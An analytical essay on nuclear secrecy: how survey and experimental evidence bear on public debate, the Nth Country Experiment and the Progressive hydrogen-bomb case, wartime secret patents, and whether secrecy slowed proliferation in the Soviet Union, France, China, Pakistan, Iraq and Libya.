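Few Americans named nuclear war as the country's main problem. In a Gallup poll of January 1986, 11 per cent chose nuclear war and the arms race, against 18 per cent for unemployment and recession (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986). The share varied by year and poll. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Expects Healthier Economy* reported a survey in which 26 per cent named nuclear war, up from 17 per cent in 1982, because fewer people were worried about jobs.

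In 1986, Howard Schuman, Jacob Ludwig and Jon Krosnick looked into why people did not give nuclear war more priority. Many people told them that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment or inflation was a problem now. Others said they could do nothing about nuclear war.

The standard question probably exaggerates the neglect, since it asks about the most important problem facing the country today. Yeager, Larson and Krosnick found in 2011 that people rarely mentioned global warming or the environment in reply to that question, but these were the most common answers when the researchers asked for the most serious problem the world would face if nobody did anything to stop it.

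Neither reason that people gave Schuman's team depends on classification. Someone who had read every page of the SIOP could still have thought the war distant and themselves powerless. Secrecy may have added to the sense of powerlessness by hiding the decisions, but these surveys didn't test that. Fiske found that activists differed from everyone else much more clearly in their belief in their own influence than in their attitudes to nuclear weapons. Activists thought a nuclear war could be prevented but not survived, while survivalists, who stored food and built shelters, thought the reverse.

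People were also ignorant of much that was public. In a 1998 poll that Helfand and colleagues cite, 54 per cent of Americans thought their country could already shoot down incoming ballistic missiles. George W. Bush reportedly said after his first presidential briefing on nuclear forces that he had no idea there were so many weapons, though private researchers had been publishing good estimates for years. In a Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey, 43 per cent of Americans said they were at least somewhat familiar with the effects of nuclear weapons, 31 per cent with whom the United States targets and 20 per cent with what the weapons cost. If classification were the main cause of ignorance, more people should have been familiar with the costs than with the targets, since the budgets are published and the target lists are secret.

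### Films as a test

In November 1983 an American network broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and dozens of researchers questioned people before and after it. Fiske found their results unusually consistent. Viewers became gloomier about food, medical care and their own survival. For a few weeks, both viewers and people who hadn't watched thought more about nuclear war, which suggests that the publicity mattered more than the film. No study found a measurable change in what people wanted the government to do. Scientists had announced the theory of nuclear winter weeks before the broadcast. Powell, in a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, finds that the public thought nuclear war no more imminent after this attention than before.

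A study of an earlier film comes closer to testing the effect of declassification. In 1970 Erik Barnouw released a documentary made from Japanese footage of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that the American military had confiscated and kept secret for about twenty years. The study, published in 1972, found that watching the film made people more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war but had no effect on the policies they favoured.

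These results weaken the critics' case a little less than they appear to. Most people already wanted a mutual freeze in 1983, so a film had limited room to persuade them, and *The Day After* did not discuss policy.

### Telling one group and not another

Experiments can separate the effect of a fact from the effect of the publicity around it. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram 2023) reports an online survey of 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in January 2023. Half of each group first spent a minute looking at two graphics that explained nuclear winter and gave one study's estimates of the resulting famine, with a note that scientists disputed the scale. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three Hiroshima-sized weapons in Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. After reading them, participants said how their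 government should respond.

| Support for a nuclear strike on Russia | Not shown the graphics | Shown the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) |
| Britons | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) |
| American Democrats only | 96 (24.6%) | 66 (15.8%) |
| All other Americans | 62 | 65 |

Support was three or four percentage points lower among those who saw the graphics. Ingram describes all the results as statistically significant, but by a standard test this gap is not significant in either country alone. If the graphics had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 8 per cent of the time in the American sample and 15 per cent in the British one. With the two countries combined, the figure drops to about 2 per cent, so the graphics probably had a small effect. All of the American decline came from Democrats, whose party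 held the White House, while support among everyone else rose by three people.

Ingram's results call for caution for other reasons too. He measured opinions minutes after people saw the graphics, and only those people had first answered questions about nuclear winter, from which they may have guessed what he was interested in. The facts he gave them were already public, though fewer than one in ten people in either country said they knew a lot about nuclear winter from any source, and more remembered it from the 1980s than from recent research.

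Later experiments have tested related information rather than repeating his. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) asked 2,957 Americans to imagine a costly ground war with Iran that the United States would eventually win. They could let it continue or end it with a nuclear strike. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent at the lower death toll and 27.6 per cent at the higher, a difference of four percentage points for twenty times as many deaths.

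The number of American soldiers at risk mattered far more. Support for the smaller strike was 13.8 per cent when the story gave no figure for American losses and 50 per cent when it gave 40,000. Total support for using a nuclear weapon also rose, from 27.6 to 40 per cent, when people who had considered only the larger strike were offered the smaller one as well. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain". This makes the Pentagon's search for smaller nuclear options seem less reassuring, though a president might not decide as the public does in a survey.

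Vivid information may sway people more than a number does. In Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells's 2021 study of a representative sample of Americans, vivid accounts of a nuclear attack's consequences reduced support for one, according to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*. In a real crisis, people would also hear arguments for a strike, so in 2025 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino paired arguments for and against one. Counterarguments largely cancelled the effect of most messages, including moral and legal ones, according to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. The exception was the warning that an American strike would set a precedent for others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

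Research on how people respond to nuclear weapons is limited. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found 256 articles published since 1987. Only 22 per cent used representative samples, and only four studies had registered their plans in advance, a step that makes it harder to search the data for a striking result. Most participants were American, and hardly any lived in Russia or China.

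### Danger, size or choices

The public had been told that nuclear war could end civilisation. Americans could read good estimates of how many of them would die, but officials kept secret most of what the United States planned to do to other people. Citizens needed more of the numbers to consent to the plans, though experiments suggest that a higher number alone would have changed few minds.

Information about choices looks more important. Graham found that Americans were about twice as aware of nuclear weapons as of the negotiations to limit them, even though governments announced most of the negotiations. Both mass movements grew around a step that a government could obviously take, either to stop testing or to stop building. In Sagan and Valentino's experiment, the only argument that survived rebuttal was about a decision's consequences.

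Secrecy most clearly damaged public debate about war plans, because the plans contained choices that outsiders could not know existed. In 1961 an American could easily learn that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe, but not that the US plan would attack China even if China stayed out of the war. Voters could have formed an opinion about that choice without knowing any physics.

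## Experiments on whether secrets can be kept or rediscovered

The case for secrecy is strongest for technical facts that would help someone build a bomb. History is a poor test of whether classification keeps those facts out of reach, because nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone if the designs had been published. But three events come closer to one. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked newcomers to rediscover its secrets, in 1979 a journalist tried to do the same without being asked, and in 1945 officials lifted the secrecy on thousands of inventions in a single day.

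### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 four countries had tested nuclear weapons, and American officials worried about the next one, which they called the Nth country. That spring the Livermore laboratory in California asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb using no secret information. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. All three had received their doctorates in 1964, and none had worked on weapons; Selden's subject was liquid helium.

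*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes the rules. The physicists could read anything unclassified and ask the laboratory's staff for experiments and calculations, as long as the staff used only published methods. The physicists' bomb design had to be "credible" and powerful enough that a few such bombs would significantly affect a small nation's foreign relations.

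The laboratory's own scientists knew the answer and might have given it away by accident, so a committee of them communicated with the physicists only in writing, to avoid "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The committee also volunteered no information, and compared itself to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether a road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is heading the wrong way.

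The physicists submitted their final design in December 1966. They had worked about three person-years, but spent almost half of that writing reports, so the design itself took little more than one and a half person-years.

Nobody built the bomb, but in April 1967 the laboratory gave the physicists the results of an imaginary test, along with a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". Most of the laboratory's evaluation of the design is still secret. The National Security Archive (2025), which published the surviving documents, reports Dobson's recollection that the bomb would have been about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A State Department notice called the design "workable". Outsiders have to rely on the government's account, though officials who guarded such secrets had little obvious reason to exaggerate how easily someone could rediscover them.

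The laboratory gave the physicists security clearances at the start because their work would be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment they produced it. Officials could say publicly that the experiment had succeeded using only open sources, but almost nothing else. The Energy Department still withholds the list of publications the physicists used, which is sensible because the list would shorten anyone else's search. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

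Building a weapon takes much more than a design on paper. Engineering, manufacturing and the production of nuclear material were deliberately left out of the experiment. According to one appendix, plants to make the material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the reports, doubted that stolen blueprints could convey the understanding a weapons programme needs, much of which is tacit knowledge learned through practice. The physicists thought their atomic bomb would work without a test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one.

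They were also an unusual team. Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that any three physicists could have done it. They worked inside a weapons laboratory with good computers, and they noted some "possible security leaks" there. A bigger weakness is that the laboratory had no second team with access to the secrets. Comparing the two teams' times would have given a measure of how much secrecy slows people down. The experiment shows that secrecy didn't stop a capable team from producing a design, but not how long it delayed them.

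### A magazine and the hydrogen bomb

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate nuclear secrecy. Morland had served in the air force and taken a few science courses in college. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and interviewing people. Unlike the Livermore physicists, he could question people who already knew how the weapons worked. According to Wilson, his sources included weapons scientists and an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb.

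Morland's article described the general idea of the weapon but gave none of the measurements an engineer would need. The magazine sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory who had no access to hydrogen bomb secrets. In *Born Secret*, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall finding serious errors alongside some plausible ideas that were new to them. They could not tell how closely the article's description matched a real weapon. Most saw no harm in publishing it, because they thought its technical information was either wrong or easy to work out for anyone able to use it. All four agreed that a country starting from the article would still need to spend billions of dollars, but one worried that publication would make the hydrogen bomb seem less mysterious and so encourage someone to try building one.

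A copy sent to another reviewer reached the Energy Department. The editors then submitted the final version themselves and asked officials to check its accuracy. The officials replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and on 8 March 1979 the government sued.

The government relied on the born-secret doctrine, so it did not need to prove a leak. As the lawyer James Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979), it had to show only that the article contained Restricted Data and that the magazine had reason to believe publication would injure the United States or help another country. The government also argued that a writer could create a secret by combining public facts. The magazine answered that its information was already public, that the predicted harm was guesswork, and that the First Amendment almost never allows a court to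 block publication in advance.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction. He accepted that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American explosion, and he doubted that the idea was as easy to find as the magazine claimed. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details of the bomb to debate nuclear policy.

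In his decision, he gave great weight to what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, but someone could later correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

Warren's view of the technical details was well supported. Even DeVolpi and colleagues, who supported the magazine in court, had thought Morland could criticise secrecy with far fewer of them. Warren's argument about risk is weaker because it ignores probability, and so would let a judge suppress anything with a conceivable connection to human extinction, however remote. The decision closely fits securitization theory. Officials said that survival was at stake, the judge believed them, and he allowed an exceptional measure. Warren spoke of annihilation for everyone, though the cabinet secretaries whose statements he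 cited had warned of harm to US national security.

### How the lawsuit gave the secret away

Before the lawsuit, the Argonne physicists could not tell whether Morland was right. They learned from the government's public affidavits that his description was essentially correct, though incomplete. Warren confirmed this in his published findings, where he described the article as more "comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything else in the public literature. The physicists complained about this breach of security in a letter to Senator John Glenn. The Energy Department then classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley published it.

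The magazine's side also learned that officials had mistakenly declassified a revealing weapons report from 1956. Warren refused to lift the injunction, and the magazine appealed. Meanwhile, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, was running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He sent the entries to the Energy Department for clearance, and the first one it classified would win. Hansen described his own conclusions in an 18-page letter to another senator. On 16 September 1979, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter, and the government dropped the case, saying the secret was out.

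Hansen's letter looks like a second reconstruction because he had not seen Morland's description, though he already knew from the lawsuit that an amateur could get close to the secret. Officials also suspected that someone had passed him material from the government's sealed briefs. DeVolpi and Marsh, who by then had clearances, compared the documents and did not find the similarities that officials had alleged, and the Justice Department brought no charges. Suing had created another risk, because the government's secret filings could themselves leak. In *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time, government lawyers describe some of those filings as more sensitive than Morland's article.

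The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979) dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc* on 1 October. Morland's article came out in the November issue, after a delay of about six months that cost the magazine at least $150,000 in legal fees, according to The Harvard Crimson's *government gives up efforts to suppress*. The appeals court never decided whether the Constitution allows the government to treat as secret something that a private person works out from public sources. Nor did it rule on the government's argument, made late in the case, that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all. By withdrawing, the government avoided a defeat that might have ended the born-secret doctrine.

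Officials were more cautious on at least one later occasion. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) describes how the Energy Department asked the physicist Kenneth Ford to make extensive changes to a book on the hydrogen bomb. Ford published it over the department's objections, and the department did not try to stop him. A newspaper story about the dispute sent the book to the top of Amazon's physics list.

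### Eleven thousand secret patents

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, by the economist Daniel Gross (2022), compares thousands of cases under a US law on secret inventions. Congress passed the law in July 1940, allowing the patent office to order an invention kept secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. Reviewers from four agencies read the applications that patent examiners thought sensitive, and a recommendation from one agency was enough for an order. The inventor got no patent while the order lasted, had no right of appeal, and could go to prison for up to two years for disclosing the invention.

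Officials issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 patent applications. The orders covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and many other subjects. On 30 November 1945 officials cancelled nearly all the remaining orders at once. Fewer than 800 were left at the end of the year, mostly for nuclear inventions, which Gross excluded from his study.

He identified 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. A simple comparison with other patents would have been misleading because reviewers had picked out important inventions, which later patents cited more often than others of the same type and year.

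The mass cancellation gave him a better comparison. An invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years, but one from the middle of 1945 only for months. If secrecy holds back later work, the early secret inventions should have done worse against open inventions of their own year than the late ones did. His most useful comparison group was 13,131 patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open. His estimates give the following pattern:

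| Year of application | Extra wait for a patent | Difference in the chance that any later patent cited it |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 percentage points |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 |

The last column compares secret patents with those that reviewers left open, and covers only applicants without contracts from the main wartime research agency. The trend is uneven, and only the 1943 and 1945 figures differ from the 1940 figure by more than chance would easily explain. Gross found no such effect among the agency's contractors. They could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, and may have had less trouble building on them.

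Several checks make the result more believable. Patents that reviewers considered but left open show no similar trend. Companies' citations of their own earlier patents don't show one either, as one would expect, since a company already knew about its own inventions. The difference appears mainly in patents filed three or four years after the original invention and then fades. Gross infers that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions, but that people didn't forget the ideas permanently.

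The comparison would fail if reviewers had changed what they chose to keep secret. They ordered secrecy for about 25 per cent of the applications they considered in 1941 and 40 per cent in 1945. Gross would have underestimated the harm if reviewers had become less selective, because the later secret inventions would have been less important, and overestimated it if they had become better at spotting important inventions. He found no sign of a large shift in traits that predict citations, such as a patent's length. He also could not see who had built on an open invention during the war, because the patent office only began printing citations in February 1947.

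### Lost products and missing words

Secrecy orders also seem to have driven companies away from the affected fields. Gross's estimates imply that a company whose wartime applications in a field had all become secret was 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in the late 1940s than one whose applications had nearly all stayed open, after allowing for their prewar records. The gap was still about 25 points in the late 1950s. The effect was larger for small companies. But patent records can't show whether a company had stopped inventing in a field or had only stopped patenting there.

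To study commercial use, Gross searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10 per cent of the terms from ordinary patents turned up in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 or 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949. The evidence covers only one company in one industry, and its rivals may have sold products that did the same job.

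He used a similar method to test whether the orders had kept the inventions out of public view. He tracked how often 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents appeared in other patents and in millions of scanned books. Until 1945, the use of words from secret patents grew no faster than the use of words from open ones. Then the use of words from secret patents jumped and stayed higher. In the books, the use of words from applications that reviewers had considered but left open did not jump.

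This is good evidence that the public did not see the inventions, but weaker evidence that the enemy didn't, since a German engineer who learned of an American radar design would have been unlikely to write about it in a book. Other wartime censorship was also in force, so the secrecy can't all be attributed to the patent orders. The fields with the most secrecy orders kept growing quickly after the war, which suggests that the orders may have done only limited harm to American invention as a whole.

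### Knowing that there is an answer

The patent orders apparently kept inventions secret for years, whereas a few newcomers at Livermore worked out a secret bomb design with less than two person-years of design work. Part of the reason may be that the newcomers knew what to look for. A secret patent was a deep secret, in that competitors had never heard of the invention and so had no reason to try to reproduce it. After Hiroshima, everyone knew that an atomic bomb worked. The Livermore physicists listed this among their advantages over the Manhattan Project scientists, along with two decades of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Morland likewise knew that hydrogen bombs worked, and everyone else then learned from the lawsuit that he had more or less found out how.

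The cases differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the cause. The patent orders, for example, only had to last through a war that most of the inventors wanted to win, and no one knows how many outsiders tried to work out the design of a bomb and gave up. But if the explanation is right, governments that rely on nuclear deterrence can't avoid giving away the most useful hint, because they need their rivals to believe that the weapons work.

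The idea behind the American hydrogen bomb dated from 1951 and reached the readers of *The Progressive* 28 years later. By then, four other governments had built hydrogen bombs, including the Soviet government, from which American officials had most wanted to keep the secret. Secrecy seems to have kept the idea from the public for those 28 years, though perhaps few outsiders had looked for it.

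## Did nuclear secrecy slow the spread of the bomb?

Eight countries besides the United States have nuclear weapons, and South Africa built six bombs before dismantling them. Secrecy did not keep the bomb from every state that wanted it, but it may have delayed some of them by years and contributed to others' decisions to give up. Historians can look for its effect by comparing governments that obtained very different amounts of secret information and examining what delayed each one.

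### What the Soviet Union learned

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the United States published an account of how it had made the bomb, written by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth at General Groves's request. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Smyth Report described the project's laboratories and plants and the basic physics of fission. The physicist Frank von Hippel explains that it also showed former project workers and journalists which information was still secret. Groves wanted to protect the details and thought reporters would soon piece together the general outline anyway. Some critics thought the outline needed more protection than the details, because a government that knew which methods had worked could find the details for itself.

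Soviet officials read the report closely. American officials had removed a sentence about an unexpected reactor problem for the second edition, but the Russian translation included it, so someone had probably compared the two editions. But the report was an incomplete guide. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup* calls it "brilliantly misleading" because it focused on physics, while the harder problems were in engineering.

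Spies supplied much of what Smyth had left out. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the Nagasaki bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, separately passed on information about the same design, so Soviet officials could check one account against the other. Need-to-know rules offered little protection against Fuchs because his job required access to the information he passed on.

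The Soviet Union still needed four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis attributes this to the need to create an entire nuclear industry. Wellerstein told D'Agostino that Soviet scientists used Fuchs's data more as a goal and a check on their own work than as a blueprint. They couldn't simply copy the bomb, because Soviet glues, washers and solder differed from American ones. The historian Michael Gordin, quoted by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, points out that the scientists had to measure the properties of these materials themselves.

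In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Soviet designers first tested a copy of the American bomb, then about two years later, in September 1951, tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful. That gap suggests the stolen design saved them about two years, or somewhat more if building the copy taught them things they used in their own bomb.

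But uranium supply limited the speed of much of the programme. The Soviet Union had mined very little before 1945, and the roughly 100 tonnes that its teams found in defeated Germany reportedly saved about a year. The designers had the American plans in 1945 but had to wait until 1949 for enough plutonium, and in those four years they might have found a workable design without them. Some analysts have credited captured German scientists with saving five to ten years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. That seems far too high for the first bomb, since the Germans' best-known contribution, a machine for enriching uranium, matured only in the 1950s.

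If these estimates are right, perfect secrecy about the design would have delayed the Soviet bomb by perhaps two years, from 1949 to 1951, much less than the twenty years Groves expected.

### Britain, France and China

Britain had better access to American bomb research than the Soviet Union did. Its scientists had worked openly at Los Alamos until the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off American information. Yet Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952, nearly six years after Attlee's small committee decided to build it. The country was short of money and skilled workers, and it had to build its own reactors to make plutonium. The cut-off probably also delayed the British, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other obstacles. In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, the United States changed its law and began sharing weapon designs again.

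The hydrogen bomb is a better test of whether keeping an idea secret can delay a government. The idea that made the American weapon work dated from 1951, after Fuchs had confessed, so he could not have passed it on. Each later country also had or was building the plants and laboratories it needed by the time it began serious work on a hydrogen bomb. The table counts only hydrogen bombs of the type that all five countries eventually adopted.

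| Country | First atomic test | First hydrogen bomb test | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 |

France took the longest, even though four other countries had shown that the weapon worked. According to Pierre Billaud, who worked on the French bomb, his colleague Michel Carayol proposed the right idea in 1967, but the team did not commit to it until a British official hinted that autumn that it was correct. The French government had also given the project low priority until the mid-1960s, so secrecy does not explain the whole delay, though it probably explains some of it. France is the best example of secrecy about a design delaying an advanced country.

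China was much poorer and took less than three years to get from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. That interval slightly understates the time it needed, because Chinese theorists had begun work on the hydrogen bomb in about 1960, before the country had an atomic one. Some American writers suspect that spies or the debris from foreign tests helped China, while Chinese accounts credit the theorists. Either way, American secrecy did not delay China for long.

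### Knowledge that nobody can write down

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi offered an explanation of why programmes with good information still took so long, and it has shaped the debate since. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into that form and perhaps nobody could. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions.

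In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that designers depend heavily on tacit skills. Physicists on the Manhattan Project had expected the design to be easy once they had the material. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner had therefore advised Edward Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. Later programmes had to acquire these skills by trial and error, even when they had stolen or inherited the documents.

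Dennis also cites the American laboratories, which needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about 50 people with that level of judgement. When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests failed so badly that one didn't knock down the tower holding the device.

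MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", because anyone who wanted them again would partly have to reinvent them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) uses this argument to suggest how states might make disarmament last.

Their theory is awkward for both sides of the dispute about secrecy. It implies that officials overestimate both the harm from leaking a document and the protection from classifying it. A government that believed the theory would worry more about where its experienced designers went to work than about which documents historians read.

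There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on the theory. As Dennis acknowledges, Livermore's designers were deliberately trying new designs and materials, so their failures show how hard it is to innovate more than how hard it is to copy. The slow programmes also lacked money and uranium, which would have delayed them however skilled their staff. The participants in the Nth Country Experiment had no weapons experience but produced a workable design, though they never had to build it.

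Machines can also take over work that once required tacit knowledge. Dennis gives the example of a common laboratory technique for copying DNA, which at first only a few gifted technicians could make work. Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy. Better factory tools have likewise replaced some of the skills that a weapons programme needs. Dennis calls the lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, which seems about right, although it probably slows a programme less now than it did in 1950.

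### The attempt to hide the centrifuge

Making the material for a bomb is harder than designing one. Natural uranium contains little of the kind that explodes, and a gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning machine that helps to concentrate it. The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges in 1944. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner in the Soviet Union, later worked with colleagues there on a simple version that ran reliably. After his release, he rebuilt it at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960 in a project that the American government paid for and left unclassified. Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, observes that the machine relied on clever engineering rather than on a "secret" as such.

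Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, describes how American officials realised in 1960 the importance of the centrifuge technology they had been giving away. They tried to make the newest work secret in all four Western countries doing it. When Senator Clinton Anderson heard that the Soviet Union already had the technology, he asked, "how secret is it?" John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, admitted that controlling it might be almost impossible but thought it was "worth trying".

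West German officials worried that if they classified their research, other countries would suspect them of building a bomb. They agreed on condition that the talks stay confidential. Someone soon leaked the talks to a trade newsletter, and in October the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on the centrifuge as a cheap new route to the bomb. Burr notes that the coverage made the centrifuge's potential better known around the world. By early 1961, the Dutch, German, British and American governments had nevertheless reached an informal agreement that has lasted.

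American officials had an estimate of the value of this secrecy. In 1964 a contractor, Union Carbide, calculated how long different countries would need to build a small hidden plant. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) gives the figures.

| Type of country | Without knowledge of American work | With some knowledge of it |
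|---|---|---|
| Advanced industry, such as Sweden or Japan | 8 years | 5 years |
| Limited industry, such as Brazil or India | About 9 years | About 7 years |

According to the study, countries with almost no industry could not build the bomb alone. With foreign advisers, imported equipment and American know-how, they would need about nine years.

So officials thought secrecy would cause a delay of two or three years, though their estimates of the total development time may have been too long. A Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people had needed only 15 months to master the centrifuge and get a group of machines running together, although it had Zippe's design and American factories to help.

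Fifty years later Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who had advised the State Department, studied the history of centrifuges in twenty countries, along with formerly secret British and American studies. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concluded that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries had done so with minimal resources. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technical barrier had been real in the 1950s but had disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. He also pointed out that most of the countries that mastered centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Secrecy can't have stopped them, because they already had the technology.

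### Khan's network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Dutch centrifuge programme in the early 1970s and took its designs home. One employee had defeated the secrecy agreement less than 15 years after it was made. Khan then used front companies to buy parts and machine tools in Europe, and by the mid-1980s Pakistan had enough enriched uranium for a weapon. China also helped Pakistan, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010) its help included a bomb design, assistance with enrichment and enough uranium for two bombs. Classification cannot stop a government from giving away its own secrets, as France also did when it helped Israel build the plant at Dimona.

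Khan's laboratory later moved to a better centrifuge and had old parts left over. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), he began exporting through many of the channels he had used for importing. Iran, Libya and North Korea became customers.

Kemp's critics can point to this history. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013), in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade*, found that almost every state that had sought the bomb in recent decades had benefited from another country's classified information. Wood, an engineer, had earlier written with Kemp about how easily centrifuges could spread, so there are people who understand the machines on both sides of the disagreement.

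The two findings are compatible, because Kemp asked what a state could do without leaks, while Albright and colleagues asked what states had done when leaks were available. A government will take a shortcut if someone offers one, even if it could have managed without it. Iran's case shows how hard it is to tell how much the shortcut helped. Feroz Khan, a historian of Pakistan's bomb, thinks the network gave Iran a "head start", while Kemp argues that Iran would have done better with the simpler machine that Zippe had described in public. Dennis similarly thinks the Chinese bomb design hardly sped up Pakistan's work, because its engineers still had to learn how to build the weapon.

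### Iraq and Libya

Iraq spent the 1980s trying to enrich uranium, mainly with a method that the United States had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. Much of the information about the method was public. But the method was slow and wasteful, and by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was far from having made enough material with it for a bomb.

Iraq also started a centrifuge programme in 1987, using an old unclassified American design, but within months it was struggling to make the parts, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. German engineers then sold it secret drawings of a better machine, and by 1990 it had a working prototype. Stolen information therefore helped Iraq once it had the money and foreign suppliers to use it, though a lack of information was not its main problem.

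Libya had even less trouble getting information. It bought centrifuge equipment and a bomb design from Khan's network. When it gave up the programme in December 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its crates. Dennis questions whether anyone in Libya could have used it.

The political scientist Jacques Hymans developed this point into a general theory in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). He argues that a weapons project needs scientists and engineers who can organise their own work and report problems honestly. Dictators in states with weak institutions tend to interfere, set impossible deadlines and reward people who tell them what they want to hear. By his count, the governments that started dedicated projects before 1970 needed about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that started later succeeded, and those three needed about seventeen years.

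Nuclear weapons programmes became slower and less successful as information became easier to get, which is strong evidence that a lack of information was not the main obstacle. This doesn't prove that bad management was to blame, because later programmes also had to hide from inspectors and smuggle in equipment that earlier ones could have bought openly.

### Other ways to slow a programme

Governments have also tried to slow the spread of the bomb in other ways, most directly by controlling nuclear material. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) call obtaining this material the hardest part of building a weapon. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, international inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants. In 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion using plutonium from a reactor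 meant for peaceful research, and supplier countries afterwards agreed on common export rules.

Export controls can be evaded too, as Khan showed, but they make a weapons programme easier to detect than secrecy does. A government can read a stolen document without leaving a trace, but it may alert a supplier if it tries to buy thousands of unusual parts. Albright and colleagues recommend that officials keep lists of such goods and look for suspicious combinations. In October 2003 American and allied officials stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, two months before Libya gave up its programme.

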